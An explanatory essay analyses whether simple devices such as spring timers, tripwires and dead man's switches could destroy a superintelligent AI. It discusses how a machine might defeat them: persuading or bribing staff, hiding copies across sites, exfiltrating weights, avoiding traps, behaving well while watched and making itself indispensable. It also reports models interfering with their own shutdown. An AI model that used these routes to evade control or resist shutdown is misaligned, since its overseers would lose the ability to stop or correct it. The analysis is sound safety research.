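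How likely the four steps must be depends on what the pessimist wants to prove. The claim that a superintelligence would always defeat a simple device requires each step to be nearly certain. If each step had a 90% chance of following from the ones before it, all four would happen about 66% of the time, and the device would work the other 34%. It is much easier to refute the claim that the device is reliable, because even if each step had only a 50% chance, the device would fail about once in 16 attempts.

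### Whether the machine would know

Makers could try to keep the device secret. Babcock and colleagues set a similar requirement, that an AI be unable to inspect its tripwires in detail. But a superintelligence could guess that a device existed without seeing any sign of it, because people have published proposals for such devices for years and present-day models learn from vast amounts of published text. Details are easier to hide, since even a superintelligence can't deduce a date that someone picked by rolling dice and told nobody.

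Secrecy also has drawbacks. An electrician who has never heard of a hidden fuse may disconnect it by accident, and inspectors can't test a device they don't know about. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. Security engineers still plan on that basis. Makers who follow his advice would assume that the machine knows the timer's design, and would keep secret only what they could change easily.

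Almost any goal would give the machine a reason to survive, so most of the dispute is about whether it could find and exploit a weakness in the device in time.

### Few inputs and few weaknesses

In some contests, a fixed rule beats every opponent. In one such game, two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player takes one match, then answers every move of *k* matches by taking 4 − *k*. These replies shrink the pile from 20 to 16, 12, 8, 4 and 0, so the first player always takes the last match. A clockwork toy could follow this rule with no model of its opponent, and a superintelligence playing second would lose every game.

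A smarter opponent can't always defeat a simple device. For example, a clockwork toy can win a game if the rules allow its opponent only three moves and none of them helps. Outside the game, the opponent could offer the toy's owner money to stop the clockwork. A real device is as hard to defeat as the toy is within the game only if its makers have thought of everything a superintelligent machine could do to it, directly or through someone else.

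A mechanical timer comes fairly close to being a device that a smarter opponent cannot defeat. No argument can stop it from opening its electrical contact, because it has no way to receive one. It also has few inputs, which makes it easier to check. Engineers can test all eight combinations of three on–off inputs in an afternoon. Testing all of the roughly 18 billion billion possible 64-bit messages, at a million per second, would take more than 580,000 years. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program handles every message correctly, but the proof covers only the conditions they thought to include.

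A small mechanism can still be insecure. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham discuss cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges that computers use to establish who is at the other end. A protocol may involve only two to five messages, yet researchers routinely find faults in well-known ones, sometimes years after publication. In 1978 Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol with a core of three messages, and in 1995 the computer scientist Gavin Lowe showed that an impostor could defeat it. Anderson and Needham say that protocols are hard to get right because an opponent can alter messages at will.

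A timer receives no messages that an opponent could manipulate, but it also can't distinguish a dangerous machine from a safe one. A tripwire has to measure something about the machine, so the machine controls part of the tripwire's input. No procedure can decide in general whether a program will do harm, so the tripwire's makers must choose a cruder sign, such as traffic on a cable, and a machine that knows the sign can avoid showing it. Regular software updates could improve the tripwire, but the machine could then attack it through whoever writes the updates. Making a device more discerning tends to give the opponent another way to attack it.

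### Limits on any intelligence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, researchers at the American research organisation RAND, argue that the pessimists treat superintelligence as close to omnipotence. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* summarises their 2025 report, in which they hypothesise that reliable safeguards are feasible. They point out that any intelligence faces limits of computation, information and physics. Some calculations take too long for any computer, some facts can't be inferred from the available data, and moving matter takes time and energy. They want engineers to design safeguards that rely on these limits.

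In one example, Alice and Bob exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. AIvan starts by finding stored keys and ends by inventing new physics. As it grows more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, put their equipment inside metal shielding that blocks radio signals, and adopt ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a list of random bits that only they hold.

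A one-time pad shows what a limit on information can do. Suppose the message is a single bit, with 0 for "continue" and 1 for "stop". Alice tosses a coin in advance to choose a key bit and shares it with Bob. If the key is 0 she sends the message unchanged, and if it is 1 she flips it. AIvan sees a 1, which means "stop" if the key was 0 and "continue" if the key was 1. Both keys were equally likely, so the probability that the message is "stop" is exactly what it was before AIvan looked:

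P(message | what AIvan sees) = P(message).

The same holds for longer messages if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. Greater intelligence doesn't help a machine break this encryption, because the encrypted message doesn't contain the information needed to decode it. The quantum-resistant ciphers offer less certainty, since they depend on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard, and a better mathematician might find a fast way to solve them.

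Even a perfect cipher can fail through careless use. During the Second World War, Soviet clerks produced duplicate pages of one-time pads, which let American and British codebreakers later read parts of thousands of messages. A pad can also keep an order to destroy a machine secret, but it doesn't ensure that the order arrives or that a bomb explodes when it does. Physical limits help a defender most in keeping the machine from learning or reaching something, and less when a chain of equipment has to work.

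Critics think the RAND report underestimates the difficulty. Several of the safeguards it favours have already failed against people. In about 2010, for example, the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control computers had no internet connection. The critics add that the repeated security reviews the report calls for could take years, whereas a machine might become superintelligent much faster. A hostile machine needs only one unprotected target, and the critics doubt that people could protect everything it might use, including power stations, laboratories, water supplies and weapons.

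Stuxnet shows that isolation can fail, but not that it always does, and the attack took a great deal of human preparation. The objection about scale is also less serious for a bomb in one basement than for a whole country's infrastructure. The critics' point about speed is harder to answer, because a safeguard that people must keep revising isn't a simple device. Vermeer and Heitzenrater themselves don't promise invulnerability, but they expect good defences to make an attack slower, harder and more likely to be noticed. RAND still asks, on its *Planning and Preparedness* page, which practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

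### The people and equipment around the device

The timer has only a spring, some gears and a contact, but it depends on wiring and people. The wiring must match the drawings, and the contact must cut all the power rather than one of several supplies. Someone has to buy the spring, service the gears, control who enters the room and, if the device is a tripwire, calibrate the sensor. A manager can cancel the whole arrangement to save money. A machine that can influence any of these people doesn't have to defeat the mechanism itself.

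People can weaken a safety device even when nobody is attacking it. In 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed eleven workers. The rig's chief electronics technician later testified that the crew kept the general alarm from sounding automatically because managers didn't want false alarms to wake people at night. A superintelligence might get a similar result by giving busy staff plausible reasons to put off a repair. It could also deceive them about what a piece of equipment was for, bribe them or threaten their families.

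Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tried to show that an AI might escape confinement through conversation alone. He played a confined AI in a text conversation while a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who could win by refusing to let him out. By his own account, he won the first two games and one of three later games with more money at stake. He kept the conversations private, and five games are a tiny sample. Still, a determined person sometimes convinced the gatekeeper to let him out, and a superintelligence would be more persuasive.

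Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is "not assured" and may expose the machine. Both points are right, but exposure matters more. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of persuading an employee. If failed attempts have no consequences, the machine can try 100 times and has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If 10% of attempts lead the employee to report the machine, its chance of succeeding before the first report falls to 2/(2 + 10), or about 17%. That is still high. The machine would also try to pick people unlikely to report it, and a report helps only if someone acts on it.

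The RAND researchers would also require several people to act together. If five people must all agree to disarm a bomb, and the machine has an independent 30% chance of persuading each, it wins over all five about once in 400 attempts. But any one of them must be able to fire the bomb. If all five had to agree to fire it, the machine would need to persuade only one to refuse, and its chance of doing so would be 83%. A dead man's switch avoids this problem if any one person can let it run down and everyone must agree to reset it, but this also lets one nervous or malicious employee destroy a safe machine.

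### Random failures and chosen failures

Backups are the usual protection against a device that fails. If three devices each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, all three will fail once in 8,000 times (0.05³). A fourth device would reduce this to once in 160,000.

Real devices often fail for a shared reason, such as a flood, a bad batch of parts or the same mistake by the same electrician. Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes several ways to estimate it in the handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). In the simplest, the beta factor model, a fraction β of each device's failures comes from a cause that disables the whole group. If *Q* is the chance that one device fails, the chance that all of *n* devices fail is approximately

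((1 − β)*Q*)ⁿ + β*Q*.

Adding devices shrinks only the part before the plus sign. With *Q* = 5% and β = 10%, the part after it is 0.5%, so the group fails at least about 1 time in 200, however many devices it contains.

| Number of devices | All fail, independent causes | All fail, a tenth of failures shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 142 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 196 |
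| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 200 |

The last column levels off at 1 in 200. This is a little pessimistic, because some shared causes disable two devices and spare the third. The NRC's own reactor models allow for that. They divide failure events into fractions α₁, α₂ and α₃, which involve exactly one, two or three devices, and the chance that all three devices fail is

(α₁*Q*)³ + (3/2)(α₁*Q*)(α₂*Q*) + α₃*Q*.

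If the fractions are 90%, 7% and 3%, the result is about 1 in 550. Most of it still comes from the single event that disables everything.

These figures describe accidents. In *Schneider on Security*, the computer scientist Fred Schneider notes that earthquakes, thunderstorms and stray particles cause component failures at rates nobody controls. An attacker, however, chooses what to strike and when. A superintelligence that wants to disable three timers can look for a weakness they share instead of attacking each one separately. The relevant number is then the chance that such a weakness exists and that the machine can find and use it. If that chance is 30%, the group fails 30% of the time, even if years of testing have given an accident rate of 1 in 200. Ordinary tests reveal little about this chance, because nobody in them is looking for the worst moment to strike.

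Byzantine fault tolerance, a method from computer science, lets four computers reach a correct decision even if one of them gives false answers in the most damaging way possible. Schneider warns that treating it as a defence against attacks as well as accidents is an oversimplification. If all four computers run the same program, an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest.

Makers could use different kinds of devices, such as a spring timer, a chemical fuse and a float in a slowly filling tank. This should help, though it is hard to make their failures independent. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers wrote a program from the same specification without consulting each other. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input over 1,200 times, far more often than would be expected if the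 failures were independent. Different people tend to find the same parts of a problem hard. The three devices could also fail together because they would share a building, an owner and probably a maintenance budget.

Adding protection can even increase the danger. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at American nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, lists three mechanisms from Sagan's work. The first is a common-mode error, in which the extra element brings down the whole system, as when a new guard turns out to be a thief. If each guard has a 2% chance of being disloyal, a team of twenty has a 33% chance of including at least one disloyal guard. The second is that guards may shirk because they expect colleagues to do the work, and the third is that managers may take greater risks because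 they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simplified security system, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms, including common-mode error. AI developers could make the same mistake as the managers if having five timers in the basement made them willing to run a machine they would otherwise have left switched off.

### Acting before the device does

Even if every device has a weakness, the machine must exploit it in time. Sotos calls it "mistaken hopelessness" to think that defences against a superintelligence are bound to fail. He imagines a machine that becomes superintelligent within minutes and immediately has a perfect plan to resist attack. If the plan requires seven billion doses of a new smallpox strain, or transmitters every thousand feet around the world, the machine has to wait for them however clever it is. People could block the plan during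 that wait.

Swoboda and colleagues discuss a similar argument by Blake Richards and others, who say that a superintelligence would at first depend on people for electricity and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and would therefore want to keep people alive until machines could run the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues answer that it could make money on the financial markets and persuade people to get it what it needed. Money would let it rent computers within minutes, but a new chip factory would still take years to build.

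The length of the vulnerable period therefore depends on what the machine lacks. Sotos chose things that a machine might need to attack humanity, but escaping a timer could require much less, perhaps only one cooperative engineer.

A faster device gives the machine less time to disable it. Suppose the machine has a 5% chance each day of finding a way to disable the timer. If people become suspicious just after winding a timer that runs for a week, the machine has a 30% chance of succeeding before the power goes off. If the timer runs for only a day, the chance is 5%. Defences like those Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose would help, because delaying the machine for two weeks is as good as blocking it permanently if the timer runs out after one week.

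That calculation assumes that the machine starts work only when people become suspicious. A patient machine would behave well while it gathered what it needed, so the engineer would see no reason to stop winding the timer. The period of vulnerability could then pass unnoticed. A timer that nobody can rewind would be harder to outwait, but it would destroy safe machines as well as dangerous ones.

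## The features of a superintelligence that decide whether it can be destroyed

A timer that cuts the power to one building stops a superintelligent machine whose only copy runs there, but an equally intelligent machine with copies in a thousand buildings would still have 999 running. Whether a machine can be destroyed therefore depends on where it is, what it runs on, what it can reach and who would object to losing it, as well as on its intelligence.

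*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) breaks down the wider danger in a similar way, using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the conditions behind it. The tree has six conditions, including that containment fails, that people fail to give the machine safe goals and that nothing deters it from doing harm. A catastrophe requires all six, so removing any one of them prevents it. Destroying a machine that has copied itself is harder, because people must destroy every copy.

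### How many copies there are

Suppose a device destroys each copy with probability *p*, and the copies' fates are independent, so the survival of one makes the survival of another no more or less likely. The chance of destroying all *N* copies is then

*p*ᴺ.

If a device has an independent 99% chance of destroying each copy, its chance of destroying all of them is about 90% for ten copies, 37% for a hundred and 0.004% for a thousand. To have a 99% chance of destroying all thousand, its chance of missing each copy could be no more than about 1 in 100,000.

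The 37% figure assumes that each copy's destruction is independent of the others'. Without that assumption, the chance of destroying all hundred copies could be anything from zero to 99%, even if each copy still has a 99% chance of being destroyed. If all the copies draw power through one breaker that works 99% of the time, they go down together, so the chance of destroying them all is 99%. That chance falls to zero if the machine always manages to hide exactly one copy, picked at random.

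Shared causes of failure make a set of backup devices less reliable, and they also make a set of copies easier to destroy. A superintelligence would therefore have a reason to put its copies in places with little in common. It would gain most from one copy that is very hard to reach, because the chance of destroying every copy can't be higher than the chance of destroying the safest one. If people have only a 5% chance of finding a backup in a bank vault, they have at most a 5% chance of destroying the machine, however good their bombs are.

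One bomb could destroy a hundred copies in the same building, so the number of separate sites usually matters more than the number of copies. AI companies already use many sites for commercial reasons. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, lists Anthropic as a user of six large sites owned by three different companies.

### Copies that multiply

The formula above assumes a fixed number of copies. If the machine can copy itself while people hunt it, the outcome depends on how fast it makes copies compared with how fast people destroy them. Let each copy produce new copies at an average rate *b*, and let people destroy each copy at an average rate *d*. Let *q* be the chance that one copy and all its descendants are eventually destroyed.

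The next thing to happen to the copy is either destruction, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or copying, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). If it copies itself, there are two copies, and the descendants of both must die out. So

*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + [*b*/(*b* + *d*)]*q*².

This equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*b*, and the smaller one is the correct probability. If *d* is at least as large as *b*, the copies are certain to die out in the end. If *d* is smaller than *b*, the chance that they die out is *d*/*b* from one copy and

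(*d*/*b*)ⁿ

from *n* copies. Suppose people destroy copies at 90% of the rate at which the machine makes them. They have a 90% chance of winning if they start when there is one copy, a 35% chance if there are ten, and about a 0.5% chance if there are fifty. Acting early can therefore be worth more than acting forcefully.

Extinction can also be certain but slow. If each copy makes a new one once a day on average, and people destroy copies at the same rate, a population that starts with fifty copies still has a 13% chance of lasting a year.

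These results assume that the rates stay constant, that the copies' fates are independent and that there is always room for more copies. But the machine might run out of suitable computers, which would slow its copying. People would probably find the easiest copies first, so *d* would fall over time. A power failure that stopped thousands of copies at once would break the independence assumption in people's favour. Stored weights that nobody is running don't fit the model, because they make no copies for years and can then start the process again.

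### The hardware a copy needs

The more hardware a copy needs, the fewer places it can run. Developers train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips over weeks or months, but one copy of the finished model can run on a handful.

Developers of the leading closed models keep their models' sizes secret, so better evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Tencent's Hy4 as the most capable large open models, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up 1.56 terabytes, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from the cloud-computing company Spheron, so they would fit on a portable drive.

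Running the model takes more than a portable drive, but one server is enough. Its predecessor K3, which is the same size, barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of software for running models. It needs at least sixteen of the earlier B200 chips. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash takes up about 511 gigabytes and fits on a server with eight H200 chips, which are older still, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. Such servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but many companies and universities own or rent them.

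Smaller models are not far behind the largest ones. In August 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion weights. On a widely used index, it scored within one point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights (Willison, 2026). Pesce, in *AI Comes Home*, judged that it would fit on a well-equipped home computer and, if the benchmarks were right, roughly equalled a leading model from six months before. In 2025 Epoch AI had found a similar lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on one gaming chip costing less than $2,500. It warned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

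#### The largest data centers

The largest AI data center in November 2026, by the power available to its computers, was the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. About one in five of the data center estimates is likely to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so the true order may be different. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity and puts Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

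The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft plans to complete a site of about 2,263 megawatts in Wisconsin in 2028.

A superintelligence might not have to run at one of these giant sites, where people could find it. The sites are so large because companies use them to train models and to serve millions of customers at once. A server with eight B300 chips draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so 1,037 megawatts could power about 70,000 of them. Destroying New Carlisle would eliminate a great deal of computing power, but it wouldn't remove a model that could also run on a single server elsewhere.

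None of the models above is a superintelligence, and nobody knows how much hardware one would need. If a single copy needed 100 megawatts, only a few dozen known sites could run it at full speed, most of them in the United States. People could list those sites and watch them, but no such list would be possible if a copy needed only eight chips.

Even a very large machine might be able to run slowly on a small computer by loading its weights from disk a piece at a time. If that made it a thousand times slower, a week's thinking would take about 19 years. Such a copy would be little threat at that speed, but the machine would have survived and could run faster on better hardware later.

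#### Training another one

Destroying every copy of the weights doesn't stop someone from training a similar machine. How easily they could do so depends on how much computing the training takes, which is falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that better methods were cutting the computing needed to reach a given level of ability about sixfold a year. Three years at that rate would cut it by a factor of 216, so a training run that filled a 200-megawatt site would then need less than one megawatt for the same length of time, even if chips didn't improve.

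This trend reduces what people gain by destroying a machine, because someone can build another sooner. It doesn't help the machine survive a bomb, since it doesn't protect or hide existing copies.

### Power, chips and repair

All of this hardware depends on people to run the grids, make the chips and replace broken parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In principle, people could destroy a superintelligence by refusing to maintain it.

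How long a superintelligence could survive hardware faults depends partly on how many chips it needs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run roughly once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a server with eight chips would have a fault about once every nine months, and restarting it would fix many of them. Without human help, a machine that needed 16,000 chips working together would be in trouble within a day, while one that needed eight might run for years, particularly if it could move to another server when its own wore out.

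Cutting the power is a faster way to act, but whether it works again depends on the machine's size. A site that draws 1,000 megawatts needs high-voltage lines or its own power station, and neither is easy to hide or replace. A home computer that runs a small model draws less than a kilowatt, which household solar panels and a battery could supply.

A machine with money could buy electricity and computer time online. But it would depend on the people at TSMC for new chips until it had its own factories.

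A device that cuts off a machine's supplies takes months or years to work, and the machine has all that time to respond. Dependence on people therefore does little to help destroy a machine quickly, but it does give the machine a reason to keep people alive and cooperative for as long as it needs them.

### How fast it can act

A superintelligence could do a lot of thinking before a slow device acted. In vLLM's tests, Kimi K3 produced up to 370 tokens per second for one user on sixteen chips. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so this is more than a hundred times faster than a person talks. In the seven days the timer's spring takes to run down, the model could produce as much text as a person talking nonstop for two years. Speed isn't the same as intelligence, but a fast superintelligence would have time to consider a great many plans.

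Carrying out a plan can take much longer than making it. Suppose the machine tries to send its weights to another building. At one gigabit per second, a fast connection for an office, the 511 gigabytes of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would take a little over an hour, and the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about three and a half hours. At 20 megabits per second, a common upload speed for homes, the DeepSeek model would take more than two days. A cleverer machine could look for a faster connection or send a smaller version of itself, but it couldn't exceed the capacity of the connection it used.

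A breaker that opens a tenth of a second after an alarm could stop a machine from escaping over the network, even if the machine thinks a million times faster than a person, but the weekly timer would almost certainly be too slow. Even a fast breaker is no use if the trigger doesn't detect the machine copying itself until the copying has finished.

If copies of the machine run in several places, destroying one may warn the others. A signal crosses 4,000 km of optical fibre in about 20 milliseconds. The warning helps only if the remaining copies can do something useful before they are destroyed too, so a one-second gap between explosions might not matter, but a one-day gap would.

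A device can also destroy the machine too late to protect anyone, because stopping the machine doesn't undo what it has already done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people or other systems may already have acted on the machine's outputs, in which case the harm may continue without it. For example, if the machine has paid a laboratory to make a virus, shutting down its computers doesn't cancel the order.

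### What it knows about the device

A machine that doesn't know about a device can defeat it only by luck, and a machine that knows only part of the design has to take more risks. Suppose the makers install ten identical boxes, only one of which contains a bomb. The machine can persuade a technician to disconnect a box, but each attempt carries a 20% chance that somebody notices and sets off the bomb. A machine that knows which box is real has an 80% chance of disconnecting the bomb unnoticed. If it doesn't know, it must have all ten boxes disconnected, and its chance of success falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

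In this example, secrecy helps far more than a stronger box would, but it is easy to lose. One careless email about the real box would raise the machine's chance from 11% to 80%. Secrets are harder to keep when the machine has spread to many places, because people at every site have to install and maintain a device. If each of 50 sites has a 2% chance of leaking the design, there is a 64% chance that at least one does.

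The machine might also wrongly suspect that there is a hidden bomb, and behave well for that reason. Its makers can't count on this, since the same suspicion gives it an equally good reason to leave the building as soon as it can.

### Whether it would want to survive

If a superintelligence didn't try to stop a device built to destroy it, only accidents could make the device fail, and engineers know how to make accidents rare. Much of the danger therefore depends on whether a superintelligence would want to go on existing.

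Many writers think a superintelligence would try to survive, because almost any goal gives it a reason to stay switched on. Survival would be an instrumental goal, one the machine values only as a means to its other goals. Bostrom calls the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis, which also covers acquiring resources and becoming more intelligent.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, disagrees. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that natural selection gave people a survival instinct, and that a machine, which doesn't evolve that way, would have one only if somebody built it in.

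Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in an online debate that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun answered that the robot no longer has that reason once it has fetched the coffee. He also thought people would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without adding safeguards to the goal.

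A little arithmetic shows how much each of them has right. Let *V* be the value to the robot of finishing its task, *s* the chance that someone switches it off first, and *c* the cost to the robot of disabling the switch. If it cares about nothing else, it gains by disabling the switch when

*sV* > *c*.

For a five-minute errand, *s* might be one in 100,000, and almost any trouble or risk would make it better to leave the switch alone. For a ten-year project with a 5% chance of a shutdown each year, *s* is about 40%, and disabling the switch is worthwhile unless it involves a great deal of trouble or risk. So LeCun's reply works well for short tasks but badly for the long ones that companies also want machines to do. A superintelligence could probably disable switches with little trouble or risk.

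The safeguards LeCun has in mind would raise *c*, for example by making the machine strongly averse to touching a switch. This would work if developers knew how to give a machine exactly the aversion they intended. But they train modern models on examples and rewards instead of programming in their goals, so a machine may learn something slightly different, such as leaving switches alone only when someone is watching.

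Several authors take a middle position. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, say only that seeking power might be rational for AIs "in some cases". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that staying in operation could be useful to a machine, but denies that every capable AI must resist intervention. Barrett and Baum report a more hopeful view, that a sufficiently intelligent machine might make its own goals safe, and the reply that a disaster is likely unless people work hard to prevent one.

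Evidence from current models is limited. Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, reported in 2025 that several leading models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how an evaluation was scored. Neither result requires a survival instinct, since a model may block a shutdown because it is trying to finish a task, as Russell's robot would. A timer has to withstand tampering whatever the model's reason for it.

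A machine that wants to finish a task may care very little which of its copies does so. It might let people destroy one copy if another copy, or a successor with the same goal, could carry on. People could then mistake its cooperation for a sign that they were safe. A machine that trusted others to pursue its goal without it might not resist at all.

A machine's wish to survive can also help people, because a bomb can deter only a machine that would lose something it cares about. One of the conditions in Barrett and Baum's tree is that nothing deters the machine from doing harm. Deterrence works less well if the machine has other copies or thinks it can disable the bomb first. Some designers would instead make the machine want to be shut down.

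### Control of physical machines

A superintelligence that can act only through a computer needs people to do its physical work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a machine can have large effects without a robot body, because people and other software act on its outputs. But each person it uses may refuse, make a mistake or report it. If it controlled robots that could open a cabinet, cut a wire and replace a chip, it would avoid those risks.

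How much this helps the machine depends on the device. Suppose the makers have a bomb that goes off when someone presses a button. A machine that controls the building's locks could keep everyone away from the button without robots. The timer is harder to defeat with locks, because if the machine locks out the engineer who winds the spring, the spring runs down and the power goes off. To stay on, the machine must get something into the room that can wind the spring or bypass the contact. A dead man's switch therefore forces a machine without hands to keep at least one person willing to help it.

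More than four million industrial robots work in the world's factories, but most of them stay in one place and repeat a narrow task. A robot that welds car doors in a factory could not disable a timer in the basement of a data center. Robots that can move around and do varied work would be much more useful to a superintelligent machine, especially if companies used them to maintain data centers. The machine could then use them to repair its own servers, and maintenance work would give it a reason to send them into the basement.

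Physical control matters even more over longer periods. A machine that controlled robots, power stations and chip factories would not need people, and they could no longer cut off its supplies. But it would first have to build or take over a large part of the economy, and people would have a good chance of noticing.

### People who need the machine

People may also be unwilling to destroy a superintelligence they depend on. If hospitals, banks and power companies rely on it, destroying it could kill people even if the device works perfectly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that an organization may keep the legal right and the physical means to shut a system down, but still find it very hard to do so because it has no replacement.

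Suppose that destroying the machine would cost society an amount *C*, and that leaving it running would cost *H* if it turned out to be dangerous. If people think the chance that it is dangerous is *r*, they should destroy it when

*rH* > *C*.

If *C* is 1% of *H*, they should act once they think the chance of danger is above 1%. If they come to depend on the machine so heavily that *C* is 30% of *H*, they should wait until the chance is above 30%. A machine that wanted to survive could therefore protect itself by being useful, without having to threaten anyone.

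A timer would cut the power no matter how many hospitals depended on the machine, which is one of its attractions. But the people who depend on the machine also decide whether to install the timer, how long its spring should be and whether to leave it connected. The more they stand to lose from a false alarm, the more likely they are to disconnect it years before it is needed.

People can lower *C* by keeping older software and trained staff that can do the work, and by regularly practising without the machine. These alternatives have to be separate from the superintelligence, because a second copy of it would keep the hospitals running during a shutdown but would also have to be destroyed.

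When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, customers could switch to other companies' models, so *C* was fairly low. *C* would be much higher for a machine that had no equal and had taken over work that people no longer knew how to do.

### Three kinds of machine

These features tend to occur together. A machine that can run on a home computer can have many copies and needs little power or maintenance. A machine that fills a data center is easier to find, but it may also be the one people depend on most.

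In 2026 each leading closed model runs in several data centers, under the control of the company that owns its weights. An unknown number of people around the world have the weights of the leading open-weight models, though the largest of those models still need a powerful server to run. A superintelligent machine's makers would have to deliberately confine it to a single site, since keeping backups and serving customers are both reasons to use several.

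The figures in the table's second row apply if each location has a device that destroys whatever is there 99% of the time, independently of the other devices. They don't account for any effort by the machine to defeat the devices, so they are upper estimates for a machine that resists.

| Feature | Confined to one site | Spread over ten data centers | On 1,000 ordinary computers worldwide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
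| Copies | Every copy and backup is in one place | Known places, with backups at each | Unknown places, and new copies may appear during the hunt |
| Chance that the devices destroy every copy | 99% | About 90% | About 0.004% |
| Hardware | Can be of any size | Large servers | Must fit on a home computer |
| Power, chips and repair | People can cut the supply at one site | People must cut several supplies together | Almost any electrical socket will do, and old hardware may last for years |
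| Speed needed | Before the weights can leave, which may take hours | At all sites at nearly the same time | Faster than the machine can copy itself |
| Secrecy of the device | A small team can keep the secret | Staff at every site must keep it | People can't hide a worldwide hunt |
| Effect of a motive to survive | It tries to disable the device or get out | It can give up some sites and keep others | It can lose most copies and still recover |
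| Physical control it would need | A way into one room | A way into one room at any of the sites | None, if its owners keep their computers running |
| Cost to people of destroying it | Low if it is still an experiment | High if the economy relies on it | High, because people need the same computers and power |

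## How a simple device could know when to act

A spring can open a contact and a detonator can set off a bomb without any judgement, but choosing when to act is harder. The device should act when the machine is dangerous, but no meter measures danger, so its makers must pick a condition that a simple mechanism can check. A harmless machine may still meet that condition, and a dangerous one may avoid it.

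### Thoughts, measurements and missed check-ins

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) distinguishes semantic tripwires from technical ones. A semantic tripwire responds to the content of an AI's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. A technical tripwire responds to how the program runs, whatever it is thinking about. It might act when the program changes its own code, or when code runs somewhere it shouldn't. The meter on the cluster's data cable is a technical tripwire, as is a meter on its power use.

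Semantic tripwires come closer to what people worry about, because they could detect a plan to deceive before the machine carries it out. But their designers need to know how the machine stores its plans. Babcock and colleagues thought in 2017 that it was too early to design them, since nobody had yet developed most of the algorithms, and advised researchers to work on technical tripwires instead. Today's language models write out some of their reasoning in words, which a semantic tripwire could read. But a mechanism that searched for the word "deceive" would fire when the machine summarised a spy novel, and would miss a plan that used different words. To tell these cases apart, the mechanism would have to understand what it read, so it would no longer be a simple device.

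A technical tripwire can be as simple as a fuse. It can also be a trap, such as the fake escape routes Babcock and colleagues suggest. One example is a network connection that looks unguarded but only sets off an alarm. A program doing its job has little reason to use one, so false alarms should be rare. However, a superintelligence that suspected a trap would leave it alone.

A dead man's switch acts unless someone resets it, so it doesn't have to detect anything about the machine. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, a forum post that proposes a timer much like the one on the cluster, points out that a tripwire may never act, because its condition may never arise. The timer registers only whether the engineer came on Monday to reset it, so she has to judge whether the machine is safe. This works if the machine has killed her, locked her out or openly alarmed her, but not if it has kept her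 happy. The post concedes that a powerful superintelligence could get round any such switch, and recommends it for the weaker systems that come first.

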